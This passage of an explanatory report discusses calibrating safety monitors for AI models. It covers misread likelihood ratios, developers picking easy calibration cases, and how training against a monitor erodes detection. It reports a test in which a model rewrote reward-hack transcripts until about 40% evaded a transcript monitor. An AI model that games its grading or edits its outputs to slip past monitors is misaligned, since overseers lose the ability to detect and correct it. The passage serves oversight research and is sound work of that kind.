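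People can still misread a likelihood ratio. Someone might take 12.8 to mean that a flagged request is 12.8 times as likely to be harmful as harmless, which would make the probability of harm 93% instead of 11%. Also giving counts, such as 64 harmful requests among 559 alarms, makes this mistake less likely. Barrett and colleagues recommend presenting confidence visually, where possible, to executives without technical training.

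A more serious worry is that developers will choose calibration data that make their tools look more accurate. Including easy harmless cases lowers the measured false-alarm rate, and including obvious harmful ones raises the measured detection rate. Outside reviewers may be unable to correct for this if they see only the developer's own report, as Jurkovic and colleagues did, though METR expects different terms for future reviews.

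Developers can reduce the problem by fixing the rules in advance. Before his main agent test, Gao fixed the model layer, the thresholds and the test cases. He used the test set once and kept failed runs in the record. These steps prevent a developer from adjusting the analysis after seeing the results, but the developer can still choose easy cases at the start. An outside body could choose the cases and keep them private until the test. Barrett and colleagues also recommend outside challengers to look for flaws in a safety case. They cite an external review that found a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system, partly because the reviewers were not inclined to confirm that the system was safe.

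Calibration can also fail when a developer trains the model against the monitor. If training penalises whatever sets off the alarm, the harmful behaviour that remains will tend to be the kind the monitor misses. Suppose this lowers detection in the first example from 64% to 10%, while false alarms stay at 5%. The chance of harm is then only 2% after an alarm and 0.9% after a clear reading. The number of alarms falls from 559 to 505, which could be mistaken for a small improvement. Recalibrating on harmless requests would not reveal the change.

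Anthropic tested how well its training monitor withstood this kind of pressure. The monitor reads transcripts and had reliably caught about 90% of a set of planted "reward hacks", in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is graded. The researchers asked Mythos Preview to rewrite transcripts of hacks the monitor had caught to make them harder to detect. After one attempt, the monitor still flagged every hack often enough to count as a severe issue. When the model could make up to 50 edits and see the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of the hacks fell below that level. The test used edited transcripts, not actual training, but it suggests that a detection rate can drop quickly once something optimises against the monitor.

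Anthropic reports that it does not train against monitors that read activations or written reasoning, with two exceptions, both involving written reasoning. In one, a technical error gave the code that assigns rewards access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. The company does use monitoring results to decide how to change the training, so the monitors influence the model indirectly. To limit this, it develops fixes on separate tests that recreate the problem and keeps the original monitors out of that process.

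Outsiders can't easily check whether such a separation worked. Cotra makes this complaint about alignment benchmarks, saying it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to game them. A developer could make the check easier by disclosing which monitors influenced training and remeasuring their detection rates on new harmful cases from the finished model.
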